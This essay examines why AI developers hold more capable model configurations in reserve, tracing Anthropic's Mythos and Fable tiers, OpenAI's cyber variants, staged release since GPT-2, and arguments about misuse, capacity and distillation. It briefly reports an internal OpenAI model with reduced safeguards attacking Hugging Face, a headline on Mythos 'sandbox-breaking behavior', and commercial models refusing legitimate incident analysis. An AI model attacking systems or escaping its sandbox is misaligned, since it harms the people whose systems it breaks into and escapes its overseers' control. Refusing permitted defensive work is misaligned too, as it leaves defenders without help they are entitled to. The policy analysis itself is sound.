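# Holding a More Capable AI Tier in Reserve: Reasons, Justifications and the Decision to Deploy

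## What a reserve tier is

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic began selling one underlying model under two names. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5. For the same price, Anthropic sold Claude Mythos 5, which had some of the model's protections against misuse switched off, only to a small group of approved organisations that defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure.

A model is the trained system itself, in effect a very large file of numbers. Customers use a configuration, which is the model together with its safeguards, its tools (such as a web browser or a place to run code) and its computing budget, the amount of computation it may use on a task. One model can have several configurations. The general tier is the configuration available to any ordinary customer, which at Anthropic in June 2026 was Fable 5. A reserve tier is a more capable or less restricted configuration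 that the developer has but withholds from ordinary customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account rules that a developer puts in place against harmful use, or against harmful actions by the model itself. Developers combine them in layers. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three layers around GPT-6 Astra: training that makes the model refuse certain requests, classifiers, and a search for abuse that has already happened. A classifier is a separate AI system that flags risky requests or answers and can block them. In Fable 5, a flagged request goes to a weaker model instead of being refused, which is called fallback.

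All these layers face the difficulty that harmful requests often look just like useful ones. Cybersecurity is the standard example of a dual-use field, one where the same skill serves protection and attack. Biology is another, since it can be used for both medicine and weapons. In cybersecurity, finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards either repairing it or breaking in. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which are unknown to the people who could fix them, so no repair exists when an attacker uses them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to attack, for 27 years. Anthropic told the maintainers, who patched it, but another user of the same model might have kept the flaw secret. The help a model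 gives such a user beyond what he could get elsewhere is called uplift.

Some developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, for instance, covers a model that can find and exploit zero-days across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. These thresholds do not by themselves determine which models a developer holds in reserve. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra crossed the Critical threshold and OpenAI still released it broadly, with heavier safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, although its threshold policy had not required this, according to a footnote in the model's *System Card* (2026).

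### Four ways to make a higher tier

The simplest way to create a reserve tier is to remove a model's safeguards, since the developer needs no second model. Anthropic created Mythos 5 this way. Ordinary customers lose answers on certain topics, and most will never notice. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and the company says Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. A developer can also remove only some of the safeguards. Anthropic gave network defenders the model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and planned a version for biology researchers with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on. One model can therefore have more than one reserve tier, and no tier has to include everything the others do.

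Switching off a classifier doesn't change the refusals a model learned in training. To change those, a developer can train a variant that refuses less. OpenAI did this in April 2026 with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that "lowers the refusal boundary for legitimate cybersecurity work" (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The training also added some ability, notably in reverse engineering, the analysis of a finished program without its source code. Ordinary customers therefore get a model that refuses more and lacks a few skills. OpenAI expected safeguards like its existing ones to be enough to release somewhat stronger models broadly, but held that a model trained to be permissive needs tighter limits on who can use it. It used the same method in August for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Many defenders were then running into high refusal rates across the leading models,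 according to Axios's *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

A developer can also hold back an entire stronger model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026, when its next-best model was Claude Opus 4.6. Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, joined as launch partners, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, on terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. This is the least selective of the methods. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so withholding the hacking skill also meant withholding that general strength and many harmless uses.

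The remaining method is to allow more computing per task. In 2025 a Google model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by reasoning for hours about each hard problem. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, a small group of mathematicians and academics received that version, while subscribers received a faster one that reached bronze level in Google's own tests. The public therefore goes without the extra hours of reasoning and the solutions that require them. Google called the public version a "variation" of the other, so the two may differ in more than computing time. OpenAI has observed something similar in cybersecurity, where elaborate software draws stronger capabilities out of an existing model by making it spend more computation. The computing budget is counted as part of the configuration because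 a definition based only on the model would miss these differences.

### What a reserve tier is not

Google's bronze-level version came with its most expensive plan, which cost $250 a month, according to Engadget's *Google rolls out its most powerful Gemini model yet*. This is an ordinary price tier rather than a reserve tier, because anyone with the money can have it. Most people will not pay that much, and those who do get a more capable configuration than everyone else, but nobody checks who they are or what they want it for. The fee would also do little to stop a criminal who expected to earn more. The gold-level version was a reserve tier because outsiders could not buy access at any price. A reserve tier does not have to cost more, since access to Mythos 5 is restricted even though there is no difference in price. The successor to a reserve tier can also be sold as a price tier, as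 happened in December 2025, when Google began offering every subscriber to the $250 plan a model that built on the gold-medal variants (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*).

A more awkward case arose in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use the newest Mythos model inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without passing the checks required for direct access to Mythos. The restricted model is therefore on sale to customers who haven't been vetted for it, but in a different configuration that is limited to one defensive job. Mythos as a model that customers can direct freely stays in reserve.

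Trusted access is a programme that opens a reserve tier to users whose identity and purpose have been verified. One programme can give access to several tiers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company's Cyber Verification Program at first let security teams use its ordinary Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards; since October 2026 it has also included Mythos. A reserve tier can also exist before there is a general way to apply for it. When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic was adding partners periodically and was still planning a programme through which security organisations could apply more systematically.

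Staged release means releasing a model in planned steps, each wider or more capable than the last. It concerns timing, and a single launch can combine it with a reserve tier, as GPT-6 Astra's did. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported a staged release in which a limited set of organisations would have the model first and paying customers would have it "in the coming days". The model's strongest cybersecurity abilities were held in a reserve tier, available only to a small group of trusted testers.

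An internal-only model is a finished model that the developer's staff use but no customer can get. It is an extreme case of a reserve tier, since it exists and ordinary customers lack it. It deserves its own name because it has no outside users, so outsiders must rely mostly on what the developer tells them. Models can go through a similar stage before they reach outside users. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and by the announcement on 7 April many partners had been using the model for several weeks.

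### From GPT-2 to structured access

Developers were holding models back well before 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, but published only its smallest version. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI withheld the larger versions because people might use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released versions of increasing size that year, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November. In the meantime, four research institutions studied the model under a legal agreement or through a secured interface to the larger versions, so the unreleased versions were a small reserve tier.

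The staged release of GPT-2 contributed the idea of letting each step inform the next. In a Cornell University survey, text from the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the previous version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the largest version, and it had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay could not have protected anyone for long. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its plan partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release to study.

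Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, thought the release of GPT-2 was a poor model for future releases. The smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at fake news, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it. More broadly, he argued that someone given "how to" information knows either too little to use the technology or enough to use it for anything. But a trained model is also a tool, and a developer can keep the file on its own servers while letting people use the tool for some purposes and not others. This approach, which Shevlane called structured access, requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls, since they could otherwise turn even a system designed only for beneficial purposes into a harmful one. He mentioned briefly that a developer "could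 offer tiered access for different types of actors", and four years later tiered access was a business. He also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer, answering that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access.

Solaiman, lead author of the GPT-2 report, returned to the subject after moving to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's website, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Developers also had to decide whether to admit everyone or only selected users. Solaiman warned that approved users can get around such restrictions by sharing a password or a screen, and found that large companies had kept their language models closed more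 often since GPT-2.

Practice in 2026 only partly fits these schemes. Solaiman's gradient gives each system one place, but the model behind Fable and Mythos occupies two, because it has one interface open to everyone and another that is gated. GPT-2 was free to download once OpenAI released it, whereas the restricted models of 2026 are products. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) described selective access as a way for the laboratories to control their most cyber-capable models while still making money from them. Most importantly, a staged release comes to an end, but Anthropic has renewed Mythos several times since April and in November still kept it separate from the general version. The two share a price, but Mythos is available by application only (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

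### Readiness and need

A reserve tier with no scheduled opening date opens when some condition is met, if it opens at all. A readiness condition opens the tier once its safeguards are good enough, and a need condition opens it once a specific task or threat requires it. Much of what follows depends on this difference, because people who defend withholding a model often shift from one to the other.

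A developer can keep a tier closed until its safeguards are ready (a readiness condition) or until someone needs it (a need condition). If the developer perfected its safeguards tomorrow, everyone could use the tier under a readiness condition, even for simple tasks, but under a need condition it would stay closed until someone had a task that the general tier could not handle. If attackers began to disable hospitals while the safeguards still had gaps, the hospitals' defenders could use the tier at once under a need condition but would have to wait under a readiness condition. A developer may also require both conditions to be met before it opens the tier.

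Anthropic's handling of Mythos had elements of both a readiness condition and a need condition. Anthropic hoped to offer abilities of that level to all users "so long as we had developed new safeguards" strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, which is a readiness condition, and in June 2026 it judged that Fable 5 met it. Its partners got access earlier because Anthropic considered their defensive work urgent. When it later enlarged the group, it said that a successful attack on each member's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This description is close to a need condition, but it identifies who should have the model, not a particular event or task that would open the tier.

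Need is a more explicit criterion in a proposal from outside the companies. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that regulating bodies administer three tiers of access. Access to the highest tier would depend on four considerations: "legitimate need", the responsibility of the organisation asking, the technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. Toh and Jain do not say how great a need would make up for weak safeguards.

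## The argument from misuse

Readiness and need conditions both presuppose a good reason for closing the tier in the first place. The main one is that attackers could do serious harm with the model. As an argument for withholding, this needs four premises:

1. The higher tier gives attackers real uplift.
2. Present safeguards cannot stop them from using it.
3. Withholding delays attackers, and the delay is worth more than what legitimate users lose.
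4. Somebody uses the time gained to reduce the danger.

If the model gives attackers nothing new, there is no point in withholding it. If safeguards work, the developer can sell the safeguarded model to everyone. If withholding the model delays defenders more than attackers, it helps the attackers, and if nobody uses the delay to prepare, it only postpones the same attacks.

### The case of Mythos Preview

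Anthropic made this argument in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview. It wrote at the launch that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not handle them safely. It set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could use these abilities first. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In June it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and health care.

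Anthropic's threshold policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required the restriction. The assessments in the system card, the report on the model's abilities and risks, support the footnote on this point. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, from the automation of AI research, and from the model acting against its developer's intentions. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapon would stay low even after a general release, though "with substantial uncertainty". The system card covers cybersecurity in a separate chapter, and Anthropic named the model's skills in that field as the main reason for the restriction.

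The policy would therefore have let Anthropic sell Mythos Preview to everyone. One can credit the company with going further than its rules required, or fault the rules for not covering the danger that most worried the company. Outsiders had no written test for when a model must be held in reserve or when it may be released, so they have to judge the company's reasons directly.

### What the model gives an attacker

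Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to carry out an attack, for instance by running the attacker's commands on someone else's computer. Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at both skills, but it improved far more at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

Claude Mythos Preview scored 83% on the 1,507 tasks of CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each, which mostly shows that the puzzles had become too easy. In a harder test, Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of known crashes in the Firefox web browser, with five attempts at each, and asked for a working exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*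 (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

The Firefox figure comes from attacks on the browser's JavaScript engine alone, without the sandbox that confines a web page's code in the real browser, and nearly all the successful attempts used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. It could exploit four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one.

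Outside testers found limits too. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But the simulations had outdated software, reused passwords and no active defenders. The model failed another simulation, of an industrial control system, and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, likewise found in April that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. AISI later reported that in three of ten attempts, a newer version completed a simulation that no model had solved before.

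Test scores do not directly measure how much a model helps a person. The nearest evidence is an anecdote from Carlini and colleagues. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to work overnight on finding a way to run code on a remote machine, and by morning it had produced a complete, working exploit. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, which a criminal gang could afford, and turned up several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. Engineers at an AI company are not typical novices, though, so the anecdote is weak evidence of how far an ordinary criminal would get.

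Critics replied that other models could already find the same flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight cheap models, most of them free to download. All eight found the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, including one model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of words). One of them also recovered the whole chain of reasoning behind the much subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort runs AISLE, which sells a competing system and reports that it found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it.

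Isolating the relevant code made the task much easier, however. A real attacker may start with hundreds of thousands of files and not know which ones matter. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems to test their security), describes an experiment in which the security company Semgrep pointed Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models at the right files and told them only to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw. False alarms are another problem. When Fort gave six of his models the repaired FreeBSD code, only one correctly identified the flaw as fixed in all three runs.

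Fort also did not have the models in his experiment build exploits. He only asked them how an attack might work. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models succeed at building them. ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine through 21 of them, and no other model in the same setup did so through any. On ExploitGym, which covers 898 flaws and allows two hours for each, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Cheng and Lucas work for Anthropic, which ran its own models on both tests, but ExploitBench's makers checked the results. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Fort thinks that restricting a model makes "more sense" if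 the worry is new exploits rather than the discovery of bugs.

Mythos's results on real software vary. A scan of the data-transfer tool curl found one low-severity flaw, and its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, dismissed Mythos as a marketing stunt. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. There was little to find in curl because security tools and reviewers had already examined it closely and it is much simpler than a browser. The first premise was therefore well founded in April 2026 for attackers who needed new exploits against complex software, but doubtful for those who only wanted to find simple flaws.

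### Whether safeguards could do the job instead

Anthropic was preparing filters. Its system card describes classifiers that sort requests into three groups: prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm, which are rarely requested for innocent reasons; high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits; and ordinary dual uses, such as looking for flaws. The company planned to block the prohibited uses and many or most of the high-risk ones in a general release, but it only monitored them among its vetted partners. Looking for flaws is hard to filter because blocking it would stop a great deal of defensive work, while allowing it gives attackers a list of weak points to exploit by other means.

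In Anthropic's adversarial tests, attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as attempts to misuse its predecessor, Opus 4.6. But Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a model. It gave no figure for how often the safeguards failed or how reliable they would have to be, so outsiders had to take this premise largely on trust. The premise also held only briefly, since Anthropic released a general version with new safeguards in June.

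A more general argument holds that staged release is unnecessary if a developer's other precautions work. A narrow first release would expose no further problems if the developer's tests revealed every dangerous ability, it left a margin in case they missed something, its safeguards resisted determined attackers, and it monitored how people used the model. Staged release also matters less when each new model is only slightly more capable than the ones already on sale.

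One can accept all of this and still support staged release, because the argument exempts only developers that do everything else very well, and it is doubtful that any does. The worse a developer is at testing its models and blocking misuse, the more it can learn from closely watching a small group of users. A developer might also give everyone the model at first but hold back fine-tuning (further training by the customer) and the more powerful supporting software.

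Mythos Preview was a large step in capability, and the tests before its release did not reach the limits of its abilities. Its performance was still rising when it reached the outside testers' cap on computation, and AISI raised its estimate after testing the newer version. A developer that bases its safeguards on the first round of tests may therefore make them too weak.

### Whom withholding delays

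Even if safeguards fail, withholding a model may delay the wrong people. Commey (2026) analyzes this mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, starting from the fact that people without access to a model can look for a substitute. They might build one, steal one, buy access through a middleman, wait for a foreign release, or use distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). A state agency or a large criminal group can try all of these, but a small hospital's security team usually cannot.

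Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey chose these rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

The next step is to add up the time each group has the capability while the original model stays restricted. With later years discounted at a rate ρ, the total is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). This total increases with λ, so if adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, they also have the capability for longer. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90.

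Releasing a model adds capability only for people who still lack a substitute. The chance that someone in a group still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which the group acquires substitutes. Release at that point therefore adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability, where q is how useful the model is to that group. If the model is equally useful to defenders and adversaries, release after one year adds 0.50q for defenders and 0.39q for adversaries. Defenders gain more because they acquire substitutes more slowly.

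Two things can reverse this result. The first is that the model may be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so release helps them slightly more than it helps defenders. The second is the presence of opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a model that anyone could get but would not work hard to find a substitute. Their λ is close to zero, so release gives them almost the full benefit, and withholding the model does stop them.

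Commey then compares four policies by their total effect on welfare, counting benefits to users, harm from attacks, and the disadvantage of being unable to recall a model once people have downloaded it. Welfare is in arbitrary units, and higher is better.

| Policy | Welfare with the illustrative values | Share of 2,048 combinations of values in which the policy does best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
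| Selected defenders first, then a downloadable model with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Downloadable at once, with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Downloadable at once, with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access does best in 7.7% of cases when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3% when they are wide. The findings about what drives the ranking are more robust. As opportunistic misuse goes from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share for controlled access rises from 2.5% to 38.2%. Faster substitution by adversaries lowers it from 25.3% to 12.9%. The case for withholding is therefore stronger when the main concern is amateurs rather than foreign intelligence services.

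Some of Commey's assumptions matter a lot for Mythos. Commey treats the groups' waiting times as independent, but a powerful downloadable model would end the wait for adversaries and defenders on the same day. If that is the most likely substitute, the adversaries' advantage shrinks. Commey also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless. Most importantly, every alternative to controlled access in the analysis ends with a downloadable model. Anthropic was choosing between hosting Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations and hosting it for everyone, and in both cases it could have monitored users and withdrawn access. The point about unequal waiting applies to that choice, but the drawback of irreversible release does not.

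The evidence on real waiting times is thin but suggests that they are short. Commey cites AISI's finding, from July 2026, that the leading open-weight models (those that anyone can download) performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. These comparisons come from a few simulations, and people cannot always run the models they can download. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running its Kimi K3.

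A rival commercial model caught up sooner on some tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, in two of ten attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's simulated attacks, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. It had not caught up on exploits, and reached the top level of ExploitBench for only one or two flaws. A hosted model is also less useful to criminals than one on their own machines, because its developer can monitor it. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

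The loss to legitimate users weighs against the benefit of a delay of some months. Anthropic itself expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had roughly 200 members after the June expansion. The benefit extends beyond those members, because a repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects many people who never had access. But the excluded defenders had to use weaker models, and everyone who wanted Mythos Preview for ordinary coding or research had to do without it.

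Strict safeguards on commercially available models can also hurt defenders. In July 2026 attackers broke into the hosting platform Hugging Face. When its staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff instead analysed the more than 17,000 recorded events with an open-weight model on their own machines. The intruder was mainly an internal research model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards in a test. Commey warns against reading too much into one incident, but this one shows how restrictions can hinder the defender and not the attacker.

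I think the third premise comes out weakest for skilled adversaries and strongest for opportunists.

### What defenders did with the time

Security researchers have long faced a smaller version of the same choice. By convention, someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch arrives sooner. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Axios that staggered model releases raise "the same debate we've had for decades".

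In both cases a head start helps only if defenders finish before attackers get there on their own. In Commey's model, selected defenders put protection in place at a rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years. The chance of success is then μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). With Commey's illustrative rates, 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast adversaries (4), the figure is 11%, and an unlimited head start would barely improve it. The defenders' speed matters most, and a longer head start cannot compensate if they are slow.

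The comparison with flaw disclosure has limits. A single flaw usually has one maintainer who can repair it, and the disclosure deadline presses that maintainer to act. Mythos Preview exposed flaws in hundreds of projects at once, and Anthropic set no end date for the restriction. A released model also keeps finding new flaws, whereas a published flaw does little harm once everyone has installed the patch. Carlini and colleagues still expect defenders to gain most in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool, though people once feared they would mainly help attackers. On this view, the restriction is needed only during a transition period.

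How well that period went depends on whether one counts flaws found or flaws patched. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws they considered high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Partners can repair their own code, as Mozilla did, but Anthropic's update did not include a total for their repairs.

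The figures for open-source software are more complete and less encouraging. By the same date, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to maintainers and knew of patches for 97, according to dashboard figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

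Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90-day period, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and many maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked the company to slow down. The overload began before Mythos. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg saying that he was already spending hours a day on AI-assisted reports, many of them good. Willison took this as a reason to give trusted teams extra time, but it is equally a reason to doubt that they needed a better tool for finding flaws.

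The 90-day explanation should have weakened over the summer. After almost five months, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's totals with its public ledger of individual findings. Of 26,153 findings, the ledger listed 202 as fixed, while the company's dashboard showed 421. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check the ledger. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people can evidently find some of the same flaws, and an attacker who found one would have no reason to tell the maintainer.

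Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. The company has a fair reason to withhold them, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It instead publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check that it did not alter the record. However, the fingerprints cannot show how serious the flaws are. Anthropic also had to lower three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings duplicated others (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

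By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws, 5,087 reports to maintainers and 629 patches. These totals include flaws found by Claude models other than Mythos. The share of reported flaws that were patched rose from 6% in May to 12%, but over the same period the models flagged nearly 15,000 more possible flaws and maintainers patched about 530. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them.

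The fastest repairs came from Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. Companies used it with Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after the product's release. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code without having to wait for volunteers. Commey recommends tying a head start for defenders to milestones such as tested patches, coverage of widely used open-source components, and help for organisations that could not otherwise deliver repairs. Glasswing moved in that direction in June, when Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

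## Capacity, copying, competitive advantage and doubts about alignment

A developer may have reasons to withhold a model even if all its customers are honest. It may not have enough chips to serve everyone. It may fear that rivals will copy the model, or it may want to use the model before they can. It may also doubt that the model will behave as intended. Companies can announce one reason while acting on another, so it helps to compare what a developer did with what it would have done if a given reason were the real one.

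### Serving cost

Each answer from a large model takes time on expensive chips, and every developer has a limited supply of them. Mythos Preview was bigger than Anthropic's Opus models, according to leaked information that Zvi Mowshowitz discussed in *AI #162* (2026). Bigger models generally need more computation for each token. Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. In June it priced Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at $10 and $50, 60% less, although it expected most users to find Mythos 5 at least as good as Mythos Preview.

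The price therefore fell sharply with the general release. If costs fell in proportion, the same spending on chips produced two and a half times as many tokens in June as in April, and Anthropic might have struggled to offer Mythos Preview to everyone even with perfect safeguards. But price is only indirect evidence of cost. Anthropic may have charged more in April because large companies would pay it, or accepted a lower profit margin in June to attract customers.

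Anthropic openly told subscribers that its capacity was limited. Customers who pay by the token had full access to Fable 5 from the first day. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so heavy users cost the company more without paying more. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in Enterprise plans sold by the seat, only until 22 June. From 23 June, those customers would have to buy extra credits to use it, and Anthropic would restore the model to the plans once it had enough capacity. Anthropic suspended both models soon after the launch and later brought them back, so these dates are only what it planned.

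Rationing of this kind depends on how people pay and how many chips are free, not on who they are. Anthropic instead chose partners for Mythos Preview by the software they maintained and limited them to cybersecurity work. A company that was only short of chips could have raised the price, capped each customer's use or started a waiting list. Limited capacity may have added to the case for withholding Mythos Preview in April, but it cannot explain the choice of partners. It cannot explain the restrictions on Mythos 5 at all, since Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 at the same price, and anyone can buy Fable 5.

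Google's Deep Think is a better example of a tier set by the computing budget. In August 2025, Google reserved the gold-medal version for a few mathematicians. It differed from the subscribers' version most visibly in how long it ran, and few people would call Olympiad mathematics dangerous. Subscribers could use a successor four months later. This is consistent with cost being the main obstacle, though Google may also have wanted time to make the product more convenient.

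Developers also have a strong financial reason to release a model. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Willison quoted in June 2026, argued that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period, so a developer with spare chips would normally want to sell access to the model.

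But customers compete for chips with the developer's own staff. In *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty (2026), a pseudonymous newsletter writer, cites company figures showing that by mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices customers pay. As internal use grows, "we lack capacity" can come to mean that the company prefers to keep its capacity for its own use.

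### Copying

Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have accused some Chinese developers of distilling their models, which can take millions of questions. The risk of distillation gives a developer a reason to restrict even harmless use. Misuse filters look for dangerous subjects, but someone can teach a copy to program by asking the original model to fix ordinary programs, and no single request looks suspicious. If hacking skill comes with general ability, as Anthropic believes, a rival that copied only the harmless skills might also acquire some of the dangerous ones.

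Anthropic worries about even fairly small amounts of copying. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report counted an attack as successful if the attacker collected roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copy then became measurably better at coding, offensive hacking or biology. A software company could produce that many transcripts in normal work, so a developer that cut off heavy users would lose legitimate customers. A copier could also avoid the cutoff by spreading the questions over many accounts.

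Nobody outside the company can distil a model that has no outside users. Restricting the model to about 50 known organisations gives nearly as much protection, since each has a contract and a reputation to lose. This protection is also a reason against early general release, because rivals can learn only from the answers of older models for as long as the new one stays in reserve.

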